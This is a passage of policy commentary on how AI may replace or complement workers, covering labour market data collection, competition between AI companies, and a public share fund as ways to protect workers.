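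Better data would help governments notice whether AI is replacing workers or complementing them. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends frequent surveys of how companies use AI, closer tracking of people who change jobs, and prepared responses that governments can use quickly. These measures cost little compared with paying for the wrong programme for several years.

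Competition between AI companies would also help workers in both cases. If AI opens jobs to more people, competition stops the program's owner from taking the gain, as the monopolist did in the example of the specialist. If AI replaces workers, competition at least makes what they buy cheaper.

Shared ownership is harder to arrange once AI has begun replacing workers, because people buy shares out of their wages, and those who lose their jobs first may never build up enough to live on. A public fund that held shares for everyone would avoid this problem and still pay a return if AI made workers more valuable. If Brynjolfsson is right about bargaining power, workers have a better chance of getting such a fund while employers still need them.
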